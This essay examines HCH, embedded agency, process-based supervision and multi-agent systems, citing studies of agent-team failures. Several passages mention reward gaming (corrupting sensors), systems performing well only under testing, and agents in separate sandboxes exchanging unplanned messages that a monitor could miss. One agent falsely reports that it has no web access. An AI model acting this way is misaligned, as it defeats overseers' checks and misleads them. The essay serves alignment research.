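| 20 thorough reports | 120 minutes | ten reports, and nothing on the other ten neighbourhoods |

A copy that treats the other nineteen as fixed sees that a thorough report would add only three minutes, and may decide the detail is worth it. The other copies reason the same way, and if they all write thorough reports, Hugh learns nothing about half the neighbourhoods. A copy that asks what everyone in its position should do will write the short report. In weak HCH the copies cannot send each other messages, so they cannot agree on a length beforehand.

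The first copy reasons in the style of causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action by what it causes. The second picks the best policy *ex ante*, before taking into account which copy it is. Newcomb's problem is the standard example of the difference. A reliable predictor offers you an opaque box and a clear box containing $1,000. It has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. Under CDT, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. But people with that policy end up with $1,000, while people who take only the opaque box end up with $1,000,000.

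Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study a way to reconcile the two approaches. The predictor may have simulated you to make its prediction, so perhaps you should give some credence to being the simulation. Suppose that credence is one half, and that you want the real you to get the money even if you are the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it, which is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 in expectation. If you are real, taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000, which is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 in expectation. CDT therefore recommends taking one box.

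Hugh has more reason for this kind of doubt than someone facing Newcomb's problem, since nearly every node in a large tree is a copy. Unless the wording of a question reveals it, he cannot tell whether his answer will leave the tree or go to another Hugh. M(q) has only one value, so the same answer has to work in both cases. His policy also affects which copies exist, since if he answers a question alone, he never creates the nodes that would have helped him.

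None of this does much harm in the case of the twenty reports, because all the copies want to help the same person, and he can ask them to keep their reports to three minutes. Choices that nobody planned for are more worrying. If Hugh is wrong about when to ignore his instructions, every copy that meets such a case will make the same mistake, with no colleague of a different temperament to object.

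Consulting more copies does not reduce errors of this kind. If three people each get a question wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Three exact copies who read the same question in the same state make the same error, so the rate stays at 5%.

A defender of HCH could reply that Hugh can use the tree to study decision theory before he relies on any particular view of it. This plan is reasonable, but it depends on his starting view being good enough for him to run the inquiry. Every node uses whatever theory Hugh already has of what a decision controls, because HCH does not supply one.

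### Humans are embedded too

So far we have treated Hugh as a safe starting point and only the tree around him as unrealistic. Wentworth challenges that starting point in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019), arguing that most of the trouble researchers have in defining what a person wants comes from people being embedded agents.

Wentworth's first example is an AI that learns what its operator wants from what the operator types. The AI might seize control of the keyboard, or a cat might walk across it. A programmer might add a filter for the cat's typing, but the filter might also remove strange but important messages from the operator. Voice recognition would be only slightly better. Wentworth thinks nothing in the world corresponds exactly to the human's output channel, so giving the AI uncertainty about where the channel is would not solve the problem. One commenter preferred the weaker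 claim that people can create channels but cannot make one that is safe from tampering.

Wentworth's other examples concern the person at the keyboard. An AI that recognizes humans by their appearance could drug or replace one without detecting a relevant change. People want different things when drunk, but they sometimes drink to become less inhibited, so ignoring every drunken choice would ignore something they wanted while sober. Someone may make a binding commitment and later regret it as their values change. Wentworth once switched sides on a political question in about half an hour, after hearing an argument new to him.

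These examples make h harder to specify. Someone has to decide which Hugh to copy, at what age and in what mood. Over the next hour or day, each copy might then change its mind because of an argument the other copies never hear. Wentworth was writing about human values in general, so applying his point to HCH is an inference. A reply from one of the two creators of "Embedded Agency" supports the general point. He said that he had the parallel with humans in mind when he first presented their division of the subject, and that they had avoided mentioning AI in most of the illustrated version.

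Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, thought common sense already handles most or all of these problems, and he expected machine-learning systems to acquire it because useful tasks require it. A human assistant, for example, does not mistake a cat's typing for an order. Toddlers are often too literal but grow out of it, so common sense can be learned. It also helps with prediction, since a system given the sentence "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce" will estimate the number better if it has learned that people exaggerate. Shah saw two remaining problems. The system has to use its common sense when it interprets instructions, which he thought might happen automatically if people gave them in ordinary language. It also must not deceive anyone, which he considered mostly separate from embeddedness.

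Wentworth replied that people can solve these problems by intuition without knowing how to build that intuition into a machine. He also distinguished understanding from caring. An AI whose objective is to maximize the numbers coming from a keyboard may understand that a cat is typing and still have no reason to discount the cat's input.

Shah agreed about systems with an objective of that kind, but hoped to train one that works differently. People would reward it for following instructions, and it might most naturally learn to predict what a real person would think of each action. Wentworth objected that the most accurate predictor of the training data would model the whole physical setup, including the keyboard. If typing something into a keyboard cannot solve a problem, predicting what a human would type cannot solve it either. Shah accepted this for the most predictive system possible,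 but expected real training to produce something else, because predicting what a person wants takes much less computation than simulating the room they are in. He called this an empirical prediction that might not hold for arbitrarily powerful systems, and Wentworth agreed.

That agreement is awkward for HCH, because Shah's defence relies on training that stops short of perfect prediction, whereas iterated amplification reaches HCH only in the limit of a perfect predictor. In that limit, the model would also learn to reproduce whatever the recording process introduced into Hugh's answers, such as typing errors and missing messages. paulfchristiano's definition of HCH excludes this noise by assuming that h is a clean function. Perfect training would therefore produce a model slightly different from HCH, and someone has to decide what counts as Hugh's answer before training begins.

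For less extreme systems, the evidence since 2019 has mostly favoured Shah. Language models usually interpret a request as the person meant it, without a formal account of what a person is. Some critics of MIRI's approach also point to Constitutional AI, in which a model checks possible training data against principles written in English. The model is reasoning crudely about its own future behaviour. If such self-reference were as hard in practice as it is in theory, one might have expected the method to fail, but it has worked fairly well. This is still weak evidence about a system with its own reasons to mislead its trainers, the case that worries MIRI most.

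### Would a theory of embedded agents help?

MIRI responded to these problems with a research programme often called agent foundations. One topic is tiling agents, which build successors that keep the same goals and build successors of their own. Another is naturalized induction, which is how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. The programme also covers logical uncertainty and the decision problems faced by identical copies of an agent.

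In comments that Yudkowsky included in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had described real difficulties with iterated amplification. He thought progress on agent foundations ought to be possible and would help at least a little. But he did not think theories of tiling agents, decision theory, naturalized induction or logical uncertainty would make the main difficulties qualitatively easier, and he said that working on them looked to him like procrastination.

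He argued that the hardest problems in his own approach would remain in any other. Yudkowsky illustrates one of them by imagining that someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to show that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden phone signals by manipulating the computer's memory. A complete theory of how identical copies should choose would not help anyone inspect the program.

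Christiano also expected philosophical questions to be easier to work on within a definite plan than in the abstract. He could see agent foundations solving the problems rather than postponing them mainly if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning altogether, which he called a very serious handicap. He compared the choice to being told either to prove that P does not equal NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, or to beat Google to human-level AI without using large-scale machine learning. He did not find it obvious which was more promising.

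Around the same time, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The announcement, *Prize for probable problems* (2018), listed several obstacles that he thought might make it fail. One was that amplification, on closer examination, might not avoid the fundamental problems MIRI is interested in, in which case it would work only if people understood effective thinking much more deeply. His example was that an amplified human needs a model of the world good enough to notice when an AI is resisting correction and to compete with the models that other AI systems use.

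The two positions are compatible. Christiano's low opinion of agent foundations is a judgment about where to spend effort first, and the item in his list is one way that judgment could be wrong. He expected to learn from the concrete work which problems it could not avoid. Somebody at MIRI could reply that this is risky, because a system that copes with ordinary tasks may show no sign that its model of itself is bad until it faces a situation where that matters.

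Christiano gave $5,000 of the prize money to Wei Dai for a post and discussion on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Another $3,000 went to eric_langlois, who argued that giving each node little information might not protect the whole system from malicious inputs, and $2,000 went to William_S for explaining a constraint on the design. All three entries were about problems within the amplification scheme, not the lack of a theory of embedded agents. The awards reflect which criticisms Christiano found most useful, so they don't settle whether the foundational ones were wrong.

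In the comments, Christiano also gave examples of arguments that had changed his mind. For instance, discussions with people at MIRI had helped make him pessimistic about one method for making models robust. So theoretical work had already affected his plans, though it did so by ruling out a specific technique.

The critics disagree about what to work on first. Wentworth wanted a theory of abstraction before a new decision theory. He thought an agent has to be able to recognize itself in its model of the world before anyone can say what it should do about its copies, so he left the copies for later. Someone replying to his post warned that a theory developed without self-reference might need a different notion of belief once it included self-reference.

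By 2024 Wentworth's main complaint about HCH was that people are bad at delegating work. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he argued that they often do not know what to check, so the results are bad in ways they fail to notice. HCH repeats that difficulty at every level of the tree, and he wrote that his main response was "to run away screaming". He attributed to Christiano the opposite view, that solutions are generally easy to verify. Several commenters disputed this, saying that verification can be easier than generation without being easy.

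This complaint would hold even if every problem of embedded agency were solved. Hugh could know exactly what his decisions control and still be unable to tell whether a copy's report on a neighbourhood was good. Wentworth and Christiano had earlier debated one example of this difficulty, the flaws of single-hose portable air conditioners. According to a commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post, Christiano withdrew from public discussion of AI safety after he began working for the US government, so his 2018 assessment of agent foundations may no longer reflect his views.

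## The engineering view and the agents built today

People who take the engineering view start from systems that developers can build now. They divide a task among several parts, make each part's inputs and outputs visible, and measure how well the whole system works. HCH may give them ideas, but they don't mind if a useful system looks nothing like a tree of Hughs. They expect to find faults by testing, so they don't wait for a theory of embedded agents.

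This view combines two reasons to trust an answer: every step behind it made sense, and the system has done well on similar tasks. A developer can often appeal to both. But HCH is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so there are no past scores to rely on.

### Supervising steps instead of results

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) argues for process-based systems. Ought defines these as systems in which people can understand how the task is divided and directly supervise the steps of reasoning. In an outcome-based system, developers train the whole system end to end and supervise only the final results.

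Each part of a process-based system has a job that makes sense by itself, but a system can have separate parts and still be outcome-based. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has three neural networks. One turns observations into an internal state, another predicts how a move changes that state, and the third estimates the state's value and suggests moves. Its developers trained all three together to earn as much reward as possible, so the network that predicts the effect of a move need not contain anything a person would recognize as a model of the game.

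Ought's example is a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The process first clarifies the question (which kind of iron, and for what benefit?) and searches for papers. It then checks whether each study's participants were similar to this person, whether the study was a randomized trial or an analysis of several such trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. It discards studies that fail a check and summarizes the rest. If none are left, it relaxes the question and searches again. Each check is small enough for a person to demonstrate, so developers can train a model on that check alone.

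The designer can fix the steps in advance, or the system can choose them as it goes, since splitting up a task is itself a task. Hugh also chooses the steps as he goes when he decides what to ask his copies. HCH and these systems both rely on factored cognition, the hypothesis that many workers can do demanding thinking together even when each sees only a small part of the problem.

Ought gives two reasons to prefer training on process to training on results. First, for some tasks, such as predicting the effects of a vaccine over decades, the results arrive too late to train on. Second, a system trained on results eventually has an incentive to game the measurement. If corrupting a sensor is an easier way to score well than doing the job, a capable enough system will do so.

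Many real designs are mixtures. To answer questions from the web, a developer could train separate networks to write search queries, pick out relevant passages and summarize them, using human demonstrations for each. Alternatively, the developer could keep those steps but train the search strategy to produce highly rated final answers. Ought describes WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, as this kind of mixture.

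Ought acknowledges that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system's score on any single measure. If a developer starts with meaningful parts and then tunes them all for that score, the parts will gradually lose their meaning. Structured systems for vision and language had already lost to end-to-end ones in this way. A reader of Ought's post also questioned its use of limited human supervision, and thought it plausible that people should spend it on specifying the desired outcome better instead of improving a complicated process.

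Other proposals of this kind restrict what an AI system may do more than how it should reason. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) describes many AI services with defined roles in place of a single agent with its own goals. Ought places it between process-based and outcome-based systems, because the overall division of roles is clear but developers train each service on results. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" (2025) that explains the world and reports its uncertainty, partly to serve as a guardrail against more agentic systems. Both proposals leave the power to act with people, and neither requires an AI system to answer as a particular human would.

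### A request inside a research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) is the most detailed public description of a working decomposition-based agent, meaning one that splits a task, gives the parts to separate model calls and combines the results. The system is a product feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's connected documents. It used Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 at the time, and details of the product may have changed since.

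Suppose a user asks for the names of all board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, one of Anthropic's own test questions. The system handles it as follows:

1. A lead agent works out a plan and saves it to an external memory. The model can hold only 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once, and without the saved copy the plan could be lost when the system cuts the excess.
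2. The lead agent creates several subagents, typically three to five at a time, and might give each one a group of companies. It tells each subagent what to find, what form the answer should take, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends.
3. The subagents search in parallel. Each one reads its results, looks for gaps, refines its next search and finally returns its findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings. If something is missing, it can change its plan or create more subagents.
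5. A citation agent finds the place in the source documents that supports each claim, and the user receives the finished report.

On this question, according to Anthropic, the team found the right answers where a single agent failed.

Early versions had trouble delegating. The lead agent sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple query. When it gave the vague instruction to research "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Hugh's twenty copies faced a similar problem, since none could see what the others had decided to write. Anthropic now prompts the lead agent to use one agent and 3–10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research, with a clear division of labour.

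Unlike Hugh, the lead agent has to wait until a whole set of subagents has finished. It cannot steer them while they work, and one slow search can hold up everything. Anthropic expected that letting agents run independently would save time but make it harder to keep their results consistent.

Anthropic judges the system differently from Ought. Two runs may take different valid routes to the same answer, so Anthropic could not prescribe the correct steps in advance. It started with about 20 realistic queries and used a language model to grade each report for accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. For agents that change files or records over many turns, it recommends checking whether they reached the right final state instead of judging each turn.

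The grading partly covers process, such as whether the agent used suitable sources. Even so, human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative academic papers and personal blogs. The automated tests had missed this. A user might not notice it from the answer, but someone supervising the choice of sources would be more likely to.

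### Agents that change a shared project

The research system mostly reads, whereas Cursor, a company that makes programming software, built a system whose agents write and change code together. Cursor first gave all the agents the same role, but without a hierarchy they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. It then separated planners, which explore the code and create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. A planner can create sub-planners for particular parts of the code, so planning is recursive, as it is in HCH.

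The Decoder reported that a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is finished. Fortune (2026) described an experiment with hundreds of agents in January. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, described thousands of agents that worked on a web browser for a week and made the vast majority of the changes to its code. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected its code to have imperfections.

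A later version of the system allowed even more interaction. The Decoder reported that agents recorded decisions in shared design documents and could change code outside their assigned areas. Cursor let them break things on purpose, relying on the compiler (the program that turns code into a form a computer can run) to carry the change through the rest of the system. Cursor also tried showing one reviewer everything a worker had done, another only the worker's output, and a third only the project's code. Exact copies of Hugh who read the same question all make the same mistake, so giving reviewers different information is a sensible precaution, although reviewers that run on the same model may still miss the same errors.

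### How these systems differ from HCH

| | Weak HCH | Anthropic's research system | Cursor's coding system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes | identical copies of one human | a lead agent, subagents and a citation agent | planners, sub-planners, workers and a judge |
| Time limit | a fixed time for each node's own thinking; consultations take no time | no fixed time described; prompts suggest how many agents and tool calls to use | no fixed limit described; one run lasted a week |
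| Memory | none shared; each node stops existing after it answers | a separate context for each agent, plus an external memory for the plan | shared code and, in a later version, design documents |
| Channels between nodes | one question and one answer | instructions and findings; subagents cannot coordinate while they work | tasks, shared code and, later, shared documents |
| Effects on the world | none until somebody acts on the final answer | searches and tool calls during the work | changes to code that other agents use |
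| Stopping rule | a node stops when the human answers | the lead agent decides that it has enough information | the judge decides that the project is complete |
| How the parts were trained | no training; the parts are people | general language models, given roles by prompts | general language models, given roles by prompts |

HCH assumes a machine M that gives a single fixed answer to each question, but neither Anthropic's system nor Cursor's does this. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even when the prompt is the same. In Cursor's system, a worker that receives the same task twice may find that another worker has rewritten the code in between. The equation M(q) = h(q, M) therefore does not describe either system, even approximately, without further assumptions.

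Today's agents also give less reason for trust than Hugh's copies, who share his goals. A lead agent and a subagent may come from the same developer, or even be the same model, but neither fact shows that they share the user's goals. Trust in these systems has to come from tests, checks on the work, and limits on what the agents can do.

### The Cartesian cut

These limits are usually ordinary software around a trained model. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), Sainburg and Weinreb ask how the division between model and software affects what an agent can do and how much control people have over it. They divide a typical agent into a learned core and an engineered runtime.

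The learned core is the language model. It produces text, which may contain a plan, reasoning or a request to use a tool. The runtime is the software that writes the model's prompt, stores its memory, carries out its requests, and determines which tools it may use and when to retry or stop. The two communicate through a narrow interface of text and structured commands.

To search for a company's board members, for example, a model has to write a request in the format the runtime expects. The runtime reads the request, checks whether it is allowed, performs the search and adds the results to the text that the model sees next. The model then writes another request or an answer. If the runtime limits the number of searches but never puts that limit into the prompt, the model cannot take it into account.

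Sainburg and Weinreb call this division the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' separation of mind and body. They contrast it with the brain, where prediction, memory and the choice of actions are closely connected, and signals such as arousal or movement errors are continuously available. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and only afterwards connect it to tools and use its predictions to control something.

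The cut has advantages. Human writing records solutions and corrections that would be hard to rediscover by trial and error, so a model trained on it starts with useful information about how people break down tasks. The model can write a program and leave the calculation to a computer that runs it reliably. Developers can also log every request, block dangerous tools or limit how often an agent may act, without retraining the model.

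Its disadvantages mostly come from the same interface:

- **Sensitivity to the wrapper.** Small changes in a prompt's format, or in how the runtime stores memory, can change an agent's behaviour even when the task stays the same.
- **Misleading explanations.** The model's written reasoning may be a plausible story produced afterwards and not an account of what determined its answer.
- **Weak experience of consequences.** A model trained mainly on records may describe an action fluently but judge badly whether it will work or how to recover if it fails. In a long task, such errors can compound.

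Wrapper sensitivity is a particular problem for people who rely on measurement. A model may do badly in a test because its tools are poorly connected, then become much more capable after a minor fix. The test result was correct for that combination of model and runtime, but it understated what the model could do. Sainburg and Weinreb regard this as a safety risk because it makes the effects of later changes harder to predict. Their paper is a conceptual argument built on earlier research, so readers can't tell from it how often such jumps occur.

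The narrow interface of a strongly Cartesian agent resembles the question-and-answer channel between nodes in weak HCH. But Hugh decides what to ask, what to remember during his hour and when to stop, whereas in the agent the runtime makes many of these decisions. The model therefore does only part of Hugh's job, and comparing only the model with Hugh leaves out the software that does the rest.

### Three directions for agent design

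Sainburg and Weinreb place agent designs on a continuous scale according to where control lies, and describe three regions of it.

Bounded services leave control with people and institutions. The system may forecast, criticize a plan or check a result, but it has little or no power to act. Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI are examples. The main danger comes from the system's advice, which may still influence people who act. People may also start approving its recommendations without checking them.

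Developers today usually build Cartesian agents, in which the learned model and the runtime share control. They can improve such an agent quickly by adding tools, but the interface between the two is sensitive and creates bottlenecks.

Integrated agents learn to make more of the control decisions themselves, including when to seek information, what to remember and when to stop. They may adapt better in settings that give continuous feedback, such as robotics, but they are harder to inspect because fewer important decisions pass through an interface that people can monitor. Some researchers would reserve the word "agency" for systems of roughly this kind. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026), for instance, treats internal structures for goals, decision-making and self-regulation as requirements for true artificial agency.

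Sainburg and Weinreb expect designs to drift towards integration unless people deliberately resist it. As developers train agents on the results of their actions, behaviours such as choosing tools and recovering from errors move from the runtime into the model. The interface may look the same but control less of what the system does. Ought described a similar pressure in 2022. This drift weakens the argument that a system can be trusted because its parts are visible. A developer would have to keep checking that each part still does the job its label describes.

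### An interface is a different kind of boundary

The Cartesian boundary in work on embedded agency is different because it separates the whole agent from its world. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual formal version, with one Turing machine for the agent and another for the environment. The definition allows only sensory information and actions to pass between them.

Sainburg and Weinreb place their cut inside the agent's control system, between the model and the runtime, and say that it is not a claim about metaphysics. The model and the runtime both run on physical computers, so the whole agent remains part of the world even if the interface is very strict. Someone can disconnect the power, change the stored memory or alter the model's weights without the model receiving any message.

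Demski and Garrabrant can therefore deny that agents have a fundamental boundary without denying that software has interfaces. An engineer can build and use an interface without solving the problems of embedded agents. The two positions conflict only if the engineer assumes that the interface works like the boundary in the formal model, letting only permitted messages through. HCH is defined so that this assumption holds, but in a real system somebody has to test it.

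### What goes wrong when agents work together

Studies of failure are central to the engineering view if measurement is to replace a proof that the parts fit together. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios. Their agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated software environment with private documents and tools, and acted for a different person or organization. The agents could list their peers and send them messages but could not open one another's files. In the legal scenarios, for example, a lead agent had to prepare a document using material that specialist agents held. The researchers examined the records of each environment, the quality of the final product, and how each agent behaved towards the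 others. They identified 20 kinds of failure.

Many lead agents never contacted anyone, even though they could see a list of available peers. They were much more likely to ask if the task instructions named the peer that held a missing document. In one antitrust case, the lead agent described an expert's report as "not provided", although a peer it had never contacted had it.

This failure can also happen in HCH, because a copy that knows how to find something helps only if Hugh thinks to ask it. Christiano's hopes for considered judgment depended partly on adults knowing to ask how to approach a question or what they had overlooked. These agents often failed to ask even when they had a directory of possible helpers.

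The agents were worse at checking each other's work. The researchers found no run in which an agent returned to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although some agents repeated calculations. In one case an agent said it had no web access because its usual browser was off, though it could have retrieved pages another way. A false claim like this could spread through the team and stop anyone from trying again. The researchers concluded that a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the communication system performs checks.

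A conflict of interest can't explain all of these failures, since 374 of the 488 scenarios were cooperative. The separate containers explain some of them, because they made certain claims hard to check directly. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose problems, not to represent ordinary use. The study is good evidence that these failures persist in recent models, but it doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail.

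Agents that debate a shared answer face different problems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several models answered a question, read each other's responses and revised their answers over several rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers mostly used smaller language models to label what went wrong in the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round, and checked a sample of the labels against human judgments.

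In 94.9% of these failures, the agents did not recover from or correct an earlier error. In 83.4%, they reached a decision in a flawed way, such as by agreeing too early. Of the 500 successful debates examined, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally frequent in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but agents persisted with a wrong interpretation of the problem in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

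Giving the agents access to relevant documents reduced failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce them. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct answer held by a minority of agents. Teams made of one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams, but they had more trouble recovering from errors, which Pitre and colleagues attribute to shared blind spots.

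These debates used open-weight models, some of them quite small, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest current systems. Unlike the debating models, Hugh's copies in weak HCH cannot read each other's answers, which removes one route to premature consensus. But the copies share all of Hugh's blind spots, and the node that combines their answers may share them too.

### From a list of failures to a prediction

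Measurement has helped researchers describe failures more than predict them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents an influential list of failures, which in its final version groups 14 kinds into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues developed the list by closely analysing 150 records of agents at work, with high agreement between the people labelling them. They also built a collection of more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks.

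More recent work suggests that the list was incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart among the list's 14. It also examined 50 of those reports individually and judged that the older list could not describe 39 of them. These results depend on how the paper matched its own list to the older one, which makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

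Another limitation is that a developer cannot tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. So each new design needs its own tests, and may need retesting after a small change. Anthropic found that minor changes to its lead agent could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

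This is manageable when tests are easy to run and mistakes are easy to reverse. It is less reassuring in the cases Ought worries about, where results take decades or the system has an incentive to perform well only during testing. Scores can also hide problems. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, a team could get credit for finishing a task even if one agent had disclosed confidential information.

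### Designed boundaries can leak

A supporter of embedded agency can accept all these results and still think people trust the interfaces too much. A container, a list of permitted tools and a message system are physical processes inside a larger computer system. Each one blocks only the routes its designers thought of, and only as well as they built it. An agent may find another route or use a permitted one for a purpose nobody intended.

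*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which involved the evaluation organization METR, examined OpenAI agents that ran in separate sandboxes but still exchanged about 1,200 messages, by Greenblatt's (2026) count. Axios concluded more broadly in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside testing environments.

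Unplanned communication matters even if no agent does anything harmful with it. Suppose a developer asks three agents the same question and treats their agreement as evidence. If two of them copy the third, the developer sees a unanimous answer that is no more reliable than one agent's, as with exact copies of Hugh. A monitor that reads only the official messages would miss the copying.

An engineer can reply that an imperfect barrier is still useful. Developers can add further barriers, watch for unexpected traffic and limit the damage if one fails, as people do with other computer systems. Sainburg and Weinreb also think restrictions at the interface remain valuable for limiting what an agent can do, even as more control moves into the model, but they don't consider them a substitute for aligning the model. The remaining disagreement is about very capable agents. If an agent can search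 for weaknesses faster than its developers can find and repair them, a long record of successful tests is weak evidence that the next barrier will hold.

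## Whether HCH is well defined

Christiano defines HCH by the equation M(q) = h(q, M), and an equation can have one solution, many or none. If this one had no solution, "what HCH would answer" would refer to nothing. If it has several, the phrase could refer to more than one answer. Both problems come from questions that lead back to themselves.

### Three ways to use the machine

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so a perfect imitation of Hugh would vary too. Suppose the machine answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p. It satisfies the equation if Hugh, after consulting it, also answers "yes" with probability p.

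Suppose the question is "Does the machine answer 'no' to this question?" Hugh checks by asking the machine. If it says "no", the truthful reply is "yes", and if it says "yes", the truthful reply is "no". Hugh therefore always contradicts the machine, which requires

p = 1 − p.

If the machine always outputs "yes", then p = 1 and Hugh always answers "no". Always outputting "no" fails in the same way, so the only consistent solution is p = 1/2. The machine also has to toss a new coin each time it is consulted. If it tossed once and reused the result, Hugh would again write the opposite of its answer.

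Now suppose Hugh always copies the machine's answer. The equation becomes p = p, which every value from 0 to 1 satisfies. This case corresponds to the infinite tower of Hughs in which nobody does any work.

Finally, suppose Hugh passes on only smaller questions. Someone gives him a list and asks whether it has an even number of items. This Hugh cannot count, but he can recognize an empty list, and he knows that zero is even. For any other list, he removes one item, asks the machine about the rest, and writes the opposite of its reply. If p_n is the probability of "yes" for a list of n items, then

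p_0 = 1 and p_n = 1 − p_(n−1).

So p_1 = 0, p_2 = 1, p_3 = 0 and so on, with exactly one value for every list. Hugh again gives the opposite of the machine's answer, but that answer is about a shorter list, so he never contradicts himself.

The answer is unique whenever Hugh asks only questions smaller than the one he is answering. If two machines satisfied the equation but disagreed somewhere, there would be a smallest question on which they disagreed. To answer it, Hugh would consult either machine only on smaller questions, where the two agree, so he would get the same replies and give the same answer. Since both machines imitate him, they would also agree on this question, which is a contradiction.

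Longer loops are harder to notice. Suppose two newspapers each print that the other is reliable. Hugh judges one by asking whether the other is reliable, and the copy who receives that question asks about the first paper, so nobody checks an article. The machine is consistent whether it trusts both papers or neither. If each paper instead prints that the other is lying, the machine can consistently trust either one and reject the other.

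### Ruling out bad solutions

In the comments on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it asked what the whole range of fixed points looks like, since some might be strange. Christiano had already noticed answers that make every reader repeat them, but HCH could also be irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Christiano agreed that if chains of questions need not end, there is "a class of solutions" even after someone has specified the human. He thought people have to work to rule out any bad ones, and he would not count on a method to find the right one on its own.

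A supporter of HCH therefore can't defend an answer by pointing out that it is self-consistent. The same problem appears in research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that affect what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that a system that predicts a probability distribution can usually find a fixed point, and so be exactly right, but its score can still be arbitrarily bad. In Hugh's coin toss, for example, the machine predicts his behaviour perfectly but gives a useless answer.

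One way to rule out loops is to give each question a whole number. Hugh may delegate only questions with a lower number, and he must answer questions numbered zero alone. Every chain of questions then ends, so every numbered question has a unique answer. The budgets in Ought's version of HCH have this effect, provided each consultation uses up some of the budget.

But on this approach, HCH without a limit makes sense only if the answers converge as the number of levels grows. Suppose Hugh has to guess when he runs out of levels, and he guesses "yes" 80% of the time. The table gives the probability that the answer at the top of the tree is "yes". The last column is for a list of three items.

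| Levels of consultation | Hugh copies the reply | Hugh contradicts the reply | Hugh asks about a shorter list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

With shorter lists, the answer is correct from the third level on. When Hugh copies the reply, the answer stays at his unaided guess, however large the tree. When he contradicts the reply, the answer keeps switching between 0.8 and 0.2 instead of approaching the fixed point at 1/2. Adding levels therefore doesn't always improve the answer, even with the same careful person at every node.

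Richard Kennaway, who proposed the rule about smaller questions, doubted that HCH gains much from it. He wrote that the result is the same answer Hugh would have reached without the machine, only faster. This is true if Hugh could work through every node himself and keep notes, but a tree with a million nodes would take him far longer than a lifetime.

### When a solution exists

If the machine may answer at random, HCH has at least one solution under mild limits on the length of questions and answers and on how many times Hugh can consult the machine in his hour. With these limits, a finite table can list the probability of every answer to every question. If the machine answers according to such a table, the probability that Hugh gives a particular answer is a sum over all the ways his consultations could turn out, so a small change in the table changes his behaviour only slightly. Hugh's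 own answer probabilities form a new table, which therefore depends continuously on the machine's table. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the two tables are identical for at least one choice of the machine's table, and that table is an HCH.

Randomness has a price. Two nodes that ask the same question may now get different answers, although both answers come from the same distribution.

The argument also fails if Hugh can learn the machine's exact probabilities instead of just reading its answers. Suppose he says "no" when the machine's probability of "yes" is 1/2 or more, and "yes" when it is less. His own probability of saying "yes" then jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, so it never equals the machine's.

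A reflective oracle avoids this difficulty because it can answer randomly at the point where the jump occurs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the device in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), about five months before Christiano posted his definition of HCH. They wanted to describe agents that reason about each other. Such agents can't rely on simulation, because each would have to simulate the other simulating it.

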